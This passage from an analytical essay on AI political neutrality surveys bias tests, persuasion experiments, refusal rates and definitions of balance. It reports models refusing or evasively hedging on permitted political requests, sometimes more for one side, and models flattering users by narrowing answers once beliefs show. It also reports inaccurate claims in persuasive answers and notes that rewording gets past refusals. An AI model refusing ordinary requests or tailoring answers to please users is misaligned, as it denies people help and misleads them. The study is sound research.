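- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- declining to discuss politics without a good reason

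The older models o3 and GPT-4o had the worst overall scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers don't score zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Answers showed little bias when questions were neutral or mildly slanted, and moderate bias when they were charged. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones, so an assistant that agrees too readily with angry users would give liberals more one-sided answers than it gives conservatives.

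OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share among political responses could be much higher, because most responses are about something else. If one response in a thousand concerned politics (an invented figure), a rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased. OpenAI's test also leaves out answers that rely on web search, although the Japanese and Dutch election tests suggest that what models read about a party matters a good deal. As Brookings complains, OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to repeat the test.

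Anthropic uses a paired-prompt test, which it has published in full. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One prompt in a pair might ask for help with the Democratic position on healthcare and the other with the Republican position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers together. The main score, for even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three good paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic separately measured how often the model mentioned opposing views and how often it refused.

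| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The comparison with competitors isn't entirely fair because Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which instructs it to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the leading models now score so close together that the test reveals little about which is more neutral.

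A high score on this test is good evidence that a model helps both sides about equally when they ask for matching things, which is most of what neutrality of procedure requires for user-directed help. But a model can score high even if its few failures all hurt the same party. The score is also weak evidence about politics outside the United States and about longer conversations, since each test consists of one request and one answer. Most of the requests also specify a side or a task, so a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when somebody asks whether the death penalty should exist.

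In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall mainly objects that both companies use their own models as graders. Anthropic did check its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the grading is consistent, but two models with the same lean could agree and both be wrong. Hall reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found that models asked to classify news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

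The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A person who asked for a persuasive essay and got a polite summary of the debate would probably not think the model had treated both sides alike.

### Asking people

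Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked the public to judge models' answers instead of using automated graders. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, removed the models' names, and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 of these comparisons, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

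Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) adds that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's models. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

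The researchers asked models whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life always has value. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged the answer left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree. People found such answers less slanted, trusted them more and rated their quality higher. Hall later reported that Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred unslanted answers, even to answers slanted their own way.

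This method measures perceived slant, which matters for public trust, and no company grades its own product. However, perceived slant depends on who is judging. An answer in favor of public health insurance for everyone sounds left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Canada. Readers can also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. That is less of a problem here because most of the 30 questions were about values, but Hall admits that people might also see a purely factual answer as biased. If a company trained its assistant only to please such judges, the assistant might become vague about facts that embarrass one party.

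### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same set of questions to newer models. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* give the breakdown.

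| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab (Arya) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI's model gave answers in favor of overturning *Citizens United*, abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. If ChatGPT answered users this way, it would break OpenAI's rule against taking a stance on questions of value. OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

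The 30-word limit probably explains part of this. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context, and a tight limit is a bit like a forced choice. The Post also tested the underlying models without the companies' usual system prompts. But Gemini's answers covered both sides nearly every time, so balance is possible in 30 words. The Post asked every question five times, and the results were fairly stable.

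Counting sides has its own drawback, since it rewards a model for balancing any question. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favor. The Post's method counts this as the more balanced answer, but it is debatable whether an assistant should treat conquest as a reasonable option.

Arya's results illustrate the objection to quizzes. In the Brookings test, it gave conservative answers to almost every question. About eight months later, when the Post let it answer in its own words, half its answers were purely left-leaning. Gab may have changed the model in between, but one would also expect this difference if training had changed its answers to quiz statements more than its explanations.

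### Grok and the causes of the lean

Grok has had the least consistent results of any major model. Brookings found that it had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. In the first round of human judging, in spring 2025, xAI's models had the second-strongest left-wing slant, and in Hall's second round, late that summer, Grok had the strongest. Grok 4 scored as almost perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's test. In the Post's test, Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. When Forum AI checked answers about the midterms, most of Grok's neutrality failures leaned right.

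Part of the reason is that xAI keeps changing Grok. In July 2025, Grok's reply to a user on X named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version gave low birth rates instead. A New York Times analysis cited by Brookings found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between May and July. Yet Hall's second round probably came after that change, so the choice of questions must matter too. Changing a model's answers on a few prominent topics doesn't seem to change its politics as a whole.

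Researchers have several partial explanations for why models in general lean left. The training text comes largely from the internet, including sites like Reddit, whose users lean left, and a company's choice of text affects the result. Post-training seems to strengthen the lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 post-trained models to vote for Biden or Trump 100 times each, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. They then tested three models as they were before post-training. A Mistral model chose Trump 53 times out of 100 before post-training and Biden every time after it. A Meta model went from 85 votes for Biden to 100, and the third model chose Biden every time in both versions.

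These votes were forced choices, but the same pattern appeared in ordinary answers. When Potter and colleagues asked for the negative effects of each candidate's policies, the post-trained models refused 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% for Trump. They also wrote more about the good effects of Biden's policies than of Trump's. In the three models the researchers could compare, answers favored Biden less before post-training. Nobody has shown which part of post-training is responsible. It could be the example answers, the people who rate the model's answers, or training for politeness and caution that happens to affect one side's arguments more. Any of these could produce a lean the company didn't intend, and the success of a simple instruction to be neutral suggests that companies can reduce it fairly easily.

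### When the user only wants information

A lean would matter much less if people ignored it. The most relevant experiment is in the second half of *Hidden Persuaders*, because its models were not told to persuade anyone. In 2024, before Biden withdrew from the race, 695 American voters each had a five-exchange conversation about the two candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 wrote down their political thoughts without using a model.

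All three models consistently favored Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show how they were leaning. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Among people who had been exactly neutral, it rose from 50 to 54.2, and about a quarter of them ended up leaning towards Biden. His lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average because a neutral person who moves even slightly towards Biden counts as a new Biden voter.

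People who used the models moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further towards Biden than people who only wrote down their thoughts. That is good evidence that the conversations had an effect, but it isn't clear that the models' lean caused it. GPT-4 was the least slanted of the three models yet had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between the models were within the margin of error. Some Trump supporters who noticed a slant became more firmly pro-Trump, while others softened after a conversation that seemed fair to them. One of them praised the model for making valid points against Biden. A better experiment would also have included a model that favored Trump and one that favored nobody.

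In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and randomly assigned one version to each of 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants first used GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. They mostly treated the model like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. Then they played the mayor of a city and, with the model's advice, divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

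People generally moved towards the slant of the model they used, even when it opposed their own party. Democrats who used a conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used a liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Among the exceptions were topics that liberals usually support, where the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties to the left.

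People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as people who didn't, so a warning label might not help much. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice it, which makes this result less reliable than the others. The experiment shows that someone who only wants information can pick up a model's politics along with it. But because the researchers chose topics that few people knew about and gave the models strong slants, it doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant's milder lean influences a choice between two famous candidates.

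### When the model has instructions to persuade

Two much larger sets of experiments, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, tested models explicitly instructed to change people's minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections by assigning voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

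In the American experiment, before the 2024 election, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 people who had said they wouldn't vote for Trump changed their minds after talking to the pro-Trump model. The figure for the pro-Harris model was one in 21, and in Canada and Poland it was roughly one in ten. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

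The *Science* experiments concerned policies rather than candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the July preprint of the *Science* paper, reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 percentage points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. People probably move further on a single policy than on a presidential candidate because they have thought about it less.

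The experimenters tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This suggests that OpenAI's ban on persuasion tailored to particular people leaves most of a model's persuasive power in place.

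Models were less accurate when they made more claims. About 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A company could therefore insist on accuracy without making its model much less persuasive, and an accurate model could still be very one-sided.

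In the newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose fundraising contest Claude won, models also competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to persuade people about British policies. The debaters picked the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching against the model didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers limited the model to a person's message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage again seems to come from the quantity of information.

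These results are strong evidence of what a campaign could do with a model, or what a company could do by secretly training its assistant to favor a candidate, but weaker evidence of how assistants affect voters in ordinary use. The participants were paid to talk about politics, and the models argued for one side throughout, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT to compare two candidates may read one answer and leave. Still, factual detail persuaded people most in the experiments, and an answer to an ordinary question can contain it too. If the facts in that answer come mostly from one side, it may persuade people even though nobody designed it to.

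Pew found that 8% of American adults were asking chatbots about the midterms. For a rough estimate, suppose that all of them voted, that their assistants leaned the same way, and that each moved by 2 points, about as much as in *Hidden Persuaders*. The average leaning of the whole electorate would then move by $0.08 \times 2 = 0.16$ points. That is too small to matter in most races, though it could decide a very close one. The real figure could easily be lower, because effects fade and some assistants now give balanced answers to most questions. It would be higher if many more people started asking, or if a company told its assistant to persuade users.

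## Do refusing and balancing make an assistant neutral?

A company worried about swaying voters can have its assistant refuse political questions, or have it present both sides and choose neither. Refusals can affect one side's supporters more than the other's, and a balanced answer can present a false claim as one side of a legitimate debate, even though either policy looks neutral in any one conversation.

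### The case for refusing

Refusing to answer keeps an assistant from giving voters wrong information, which assistants often did in Forum AI's audit and the Hungarian test. Someone who votes based on a wrong answer can't take the vote back. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) conjectures that a similar worry explains why some models declined to estimate the candidates' support in the 2024 presidential race.

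An AI assistant's errors are worse than one person's because so many people use it. A badly informed person misleads a few relatives, and people in other families make different mistakes. But OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*), and people who ask the same model the same question may all get the same wrong answer.

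Scale multiplies the effect of a political lean in the same way. If a short conversation moves people towards one candidate, as in *Hidden Persuaders*, refusing prevents the shift. However, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that preventing such shifts should not be the goal, because an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to change it. For example, a voter who learns that her senator opposed the bill she cares about should probably reconsider her view of the senator.

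The last argument concerns trust. Most Americans in Verasight's poll were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help pick a candidate. Refusing also protects the company, since nobody can quote a refusal as its position on abortion. But people who dislike the idea don't have to ask, so their discomfort is a weak reason to refuse people who do ask. When participants in Stray and colleagues' study liked a model's ordinary answer, 16% of their comments praised it for tackling a controversial subject, though the study included no deliberate refusals for comparison.

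### Who gets refused

The best evidence that refusals can be uneven comes from Timoneda's experiment. Scripted users chatted with six models and revealed their politics over seven messages. They then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. On each topic the users differed only in the views they expressed. The experiment covered five topics in 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of model, topic and type of user.

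Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal whenever the model gives no view of its own, so the figures include balanced answers as well as flat refusals. On abortion, they were:

| Model | Refused, all users | Refused more often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Neither side |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Everyone except strong conservatives |
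| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | Neither side |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six models moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can take sides when nothing is at stake. Their restraint on abortion must therefore come from how the companies trained or instructed them.

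Unequal refusal doesn't by itself show which side gains. Claude gave some strong conservatives a conservative answer and others a liberal one, so they got answers more often, but those answers didn't reliably agree with them. A low refusal rate doesn't make a model neutral either. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, but on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Whether refusal is unequal also depends on the subject. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time, whatever the user's politics. These questions asked for the model's opinion on an issue, so they are only indirect evidence about requests for voting advice.

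Other tests show similar gaps. The models Potter and colleagues tested were more willing to criticise Trump's policies than Biden's, and GPT-5 Mini often refused Japanese test voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for economically right-wing, socially liberal views, but most would argue for quite extreme left-liberal ones.

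Refusals vary by topic too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of requests about abortion but 4.5% about Gaza and 2.5% about Ukraine. A party that campaigns mainly on abortion would get less help from such a model than one that campaigns on foreign policy, even if the model treated both parties' voters alike on every topic.

The one model in Timoneda's table with no room for unequal treatment was Gemma, which refused everybody. Even Gemma was not silent, though. While strongly liberal users were still explaining their views, its replies leaned their way, reaching 7.0 on the same scale before it declined to answer the actual question. (Timoneda didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance.)

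### Getting round a refusal

Whether an assistant refuses often depends on how the request is worded. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise or criticise matched left-wing and right-wing subjects, using five wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% for helpfulness when the request began "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad", but 90% when it began "Argue that". Many of the low scores came from hedging rather than outright refusal, but in either case the user could get help by changing a few words.

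Whether an assistant refuses can depend as much on how a prompt is sent as on its wording. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that, before the 2024 European Parliament election, ChatGPT refused 10% of the prompts that researchers entered by hand and none of those they sent through its programming interface. A formatting instruction seems to have had the same effect on GPT-5.4 in the Japanese test.

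Some refusals are harder to get around than this. Gemma refused in all 900 of its answers about abortion, including the two thirds that came after the user had pressed for a direct reply. But where rewording does work, campaign staff will learn the right wording sooner than ordinary voters, so the refusal mostly stops the people with the least power to misuse the answer.

A voter who gives up on the assistant still has to decide, so refusing in order to avoid errors helps her only if her other sources are better. A Dutch voter could turn to Kieskompas, which did not ignore small parties as the chatbots tended to. An American voter in a local primary may have only campaign leaflets, a friend's opinion and name recognition, which favors incumbents. Researchers could test whether refusing helps by having an assistant refuse some voters at random and answer others, then comparing what each group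 knows about the candidates.

An assistant can still reasonably decline to name a candidate when a user asks only "whom should I vote for?" But its reasons for declining don't justify withholding the candidates' records or the arguments on each side, so the main alternative to refusal is balance.

### Maximum equal approval

Balance needs a definition, because an assistant can give two sides equal space and still give one the better arguments. Stray and colleagues draw on conflict mediation to argue that neutrality should let people on both sides trust the same source. They therefore define a neutral answer by how the two sides rate it.

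Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval that the two sides give to an answer $y$ to a question $x$. First, remove every answer that could gain approval on one side without losing any on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, written $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|.$$

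Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

To test the idea, they chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as gun control and the death penalty. For each issue they used ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged. Five models wrote their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had at most 150 words, gave each side a paragraph of the same length, and ended with the trade-offs.

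The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each person read four answers, each on a different issue, and rated every answer on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0 means strong disagreement and 1 means strong agreement, so a score of 0.68 is slightly below "agree" (0.75) and does not mean that 68% of people approved. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to a person's side on the issue, whatever their party.

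| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0% |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0% |
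| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 60% |

The balanced answer scores 0.08 higher than GPT's default answer with conservatives and 0.03 lower with liberals. Since neither answer scores higher with both sides, the one with the smaller gap between the two sides' ratings is more neutral. That is the balanced answer, with a gap of 0.01 compared with 0.12 for GPT's default. Grok's default answer also has a gap of 0.01, but it isn't neutral in this sense because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with both sides.

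People prefer an answer that agrees with them. Conservatives rated the answer written for their side 0.74 and the balanced one 0.68, while liberals gave theirs 0.75 and the balanced one 0.69. Both groups rated the balanced answer 0.06 lower, a small drop of about 8%. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2%.

Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." A company that promises balance should expect the most complaints on the issues its users care about most, even if its answers are fair.

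### What approval leaves out

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose questions of value, and that each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other. This seems plausible when a falsehood helps one side and the other side recognises it. But the two sides' ratings wouldn't reveal an error that both like, such as the claim that a popular programme costs less than it does. Stray and colleagues accept that the effect on accuracy still needs testing.

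Participants' comments give some reason for concern about balanced answers. Among the answers people liked, they praised 24% of the default answers for accuracy but only 13% of the balanced ones. They praised 10% of the default answers for evidence, compared with 3% of the balanced ones. The 150-word limit can't be the whole explanation, since the default answers had the same target, but dividing 150 words between two sides leaves little room to support either.

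The participants were all American, and they skewed young and female. The definition can be used in other countries because it needs only an issue, its sides and their ratings, but a balanced answer may not do as well in Poland or Japan.

Two sides may be too few for a country with many parties. Stray and colleagues note that their definition allows more, and suggest a method of choosing them from survey data. If the assistant can present $k$ sides to a population of $n$ people, the method guarantees a place to any group of at least $n/k$ people with similar views. With five sides, a group needs 20% of the population. A Swedish party at the 4% threshold for entering parliament would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had 25 sides, which would make it too long to be useful.

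Presenting two sides can still work on a single policy question. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares models' answers with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties and sorts the answers on each issue as for, against or roughly balanced. Presenting two sides runs into problems when the user asks about the parties themselves.

Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the advantage of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a minority as much influence over the answer as the majority, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The first reply is reasonable for an issue that splits the public 70 to 30. But in an election, the rule would give a party with 2% support as much influence over the answer as any other party, far more than Ofcom's due weight would allow.

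The study did not test advice on voting or donating, and its participants rated answers to other people's questions. That is a reasonable way to measure public trust in an overview of an issue, but a strange way to judge help with a personal request. If Spencer Pratt's supporters rated the advice that helped Mia Taylor vote against him, they would presumably rate it poorly, and the rule would give them a say over help she had asked for. Stray and colleagues don't claim that every assistant should always follow their rule. They accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and want a number of widely trusted neutral models alongside it.

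### Counting viewpoints

Another way to judge balance is to count the views in an answer. The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and an answer is Overton-pluralistic if it represents all of them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable views on a question, then

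$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of views in } W(x) \text{ that the answer represents}}{\text{number of views in } W(x)}.$$

Researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write down their views on some of 60 questions, vote on each other's statements, and rate how well answers from eight models represented them. They used the votes to group people with similar opinions. They counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

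On gun control they found six distinct views, whereas Stray and colleagues split the same question into two sides. Suppose an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and one mixed position, held by 5%. It covers two of the six views, so it scores 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it and gives about 0.66. The unweighted score protects small groups by counting every view equally, while the weighted score is closer to due weight.

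The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even a combination of the best answers from all eight models would have covered only 69% of the views, so current assistants leave out a good deal of ordinary opinion. The more pluralistic models tended to have more perceived slant (a correlation of −0.41), but that comparison included only seven models, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

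One weakness of counting views, as Stray and colleagues point out, is that adding more can only raise the score, even if the answer becomes too long to read. A model could also invent positions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support or think defensible. An answer with all six real views on gun control and six invented ones would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5.

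Flattery is also a problem for both approaches. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A company's assistant could therefore pass a test that uses anonymous questions and still give narrower answers to the users the company knows best.

### Answers that only look balanced

An assistant can mention every side of a debate and still be unhelpful. Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, describe two kinds of evasive answer. "Encyclopedia prose" is short and generic, and avoids bias by giving almost no substance. "Verdict avoidance" is longer, listing facts about both sides and then ending by saying only that the debate continues.

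The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A framing score measures whether the model frames both subjects the same way, and a helpfulness score measures how directly and substantively it does what the user asked. A uniformly cautious model does well only on framing, while a model that wholeheartedly argues whatever it is asked to does well only on helpfulness.

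They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, to do better on both. For open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", the training multiplied a reward for balance by a reward for substance:

- a balanced answer with a real conclusion earned 4 × 3 = 12
- a slightly slanted answer with a real conclusion earned 2 × 3 = 6
- a balanced answer that sat on the fence earned 4 × 1 = 4
- an empty answer earned 0

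Training therefore taught the model to favor a slight lean over an evasion. After about 1,000 training prompts, its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% on framing and 87.6% on helpfulness. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which the training hadn't used, the small model's score rose from 82% to 98%.

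An instruction to be even-handed worked less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 an adapted version of Anthropic's even-handedness prompt, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The prompt includes an instruction to end one-sided content with opposing views, and the researchers scored long digressions of that kind as unhelpful, though a company may reasonably prefer to keep them.

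AI models did all the grading, which makes the scores less certain, although the trained model scored higher on average with each of four graders. The paired subjects are a bigger problem. They include Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, as well as systemic racism and rugged individualism, which are quite different kinds of thing. If the subjects in a pair differ in their merits or in the evidence about them, describing them in matching terms is inaccurate.

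Phan and colleagues' training rewards reaching a conclusion, which also conflicts with Stray and colleagues' balanced answer. That answer must not take a side, so it would probably count as fence-sitting under that training. We can resolve part of the conflict by looking at what the user asked for. An assistant that gives both sides when asked for the case for gun control is evading the request, but one asked whether abortion should be legal can give a good answer that leaves the choice to the user. How to resolve the rest depends on whether the question is one of fact or value.

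### False balance on facts, fair balance on values

False balance means giving unequal arguments equal weight, as when a journalist presents a scientific consensus and a fringe theory as two reasonable opinions. In Stray and colleagues' study, people disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, and about a tenth of their complaints concerned false balance, or roughly one answer in 250. But the researchers had chosen questions of value, where false balance should be rare. For instance, they asked about a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing.

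Most models treat the two kinds of question differently. Timoneda reports that five of the six held firm on climate change and Nazism for every user, including sceptics and sympathisers who pressed for a different answer. Grok was the most willing to accommodate climate sceptics. The same models mostly declined to take a position on abortion, so a company can evidently train a model to be firm on one kind of question and restrained on the other.

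Most political questions involve both evidence and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 depends partly on how many jobs would be lost. An assistant should report the range of serious estimates and how reliable they are, without including a figure just because one party uses it. The question also depends on whether higher pay for most workers is worth fewer jobs for some. On that, the assistant should give the best case for each answer without choosing between them.

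Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate questions of fact from questions of value so neatly, because people also disagree about which sources deserve trust. They are right that some cases will be hard, but many factual disputes in elections are easy to settle. If a voter asks whether her senator voted for a border bill, the assistant can answer from the Senate's record of the vote. Telling her that supporters say he did and critics say he didn't would be false balance. If she asks whether he was right to vote for it, the assistant should give her both sides.

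## Can an assistant serve partisan users and stay neutral?

A refusal or a balanced answer does little for a voter who has already chosen a side. Mia Taylor wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the Los Angeles mayoral runoff, and hearing the best case for Pratt would not have helped her. An assistant that accepts her goal and helps her pursue it looks partisan, at least to anyone who reads only that conversation.

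An assistant can help a partisan user like Taylor and stay neutral if it would help a mirror-image user equally well, with the same accuracy and care and no more reluctance. A mirror-image user makes the same kind of request with the opposite aim, such as a Republican who wants Pratt in the runoff. This mirror-image standard concerns procedure, like the rule under which British officials served Heath and then Wilson. The two users will get different recommendations, and their sides may gain different numbers of votes.

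### Why help partisans at all?

The main argument for serving partisan users is that adults are entitled to decide what they want from politics, and most want one side to win. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall argues that the user should openly choose the perspective when a political answer has to take one. US government guidance on AI also makes an exception for partisan judgements that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

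The other argument for advising partisan donors is equal access to advice. Wealthy donors can already pay for advice on where their money will make a difference, and some get it from politicians. The Information reports that Congressman Sam Liccardo has been trying to steer small donations from the tech industry to fellow Democrats. A schoolteacher with $100 to give has no such adviser. If assistants refuse to advise partisan donors, wealthy donors will lose very little, but the schoolteacher will probably give to whoever emailed her most recently asking for money.

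The second argument holds only if assistants reach people who now lack advice and give them good advice. Voting advice applications have offered a limited version of this service for decades, so studying them can help test both conditions.

### How voting advice applications match voters

These websites code each answer as +1 (agree), 0 (neutral) or −1 (disagree), then measure how far the user's answers are from each party's. If $u_i$ is the user's answer to statement $i$, $p_i$ is the party's answer and $w_i$ is the statement's weight, then

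$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,|u_i - p_i|}{\sum_i 2w_i}.$$

The 2 is there because the largest possible distance on one statement is from +1 to −1. Here is an example with four statements of equal weight:

| Statement | User | Party A | Distance to A | Party B | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
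| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
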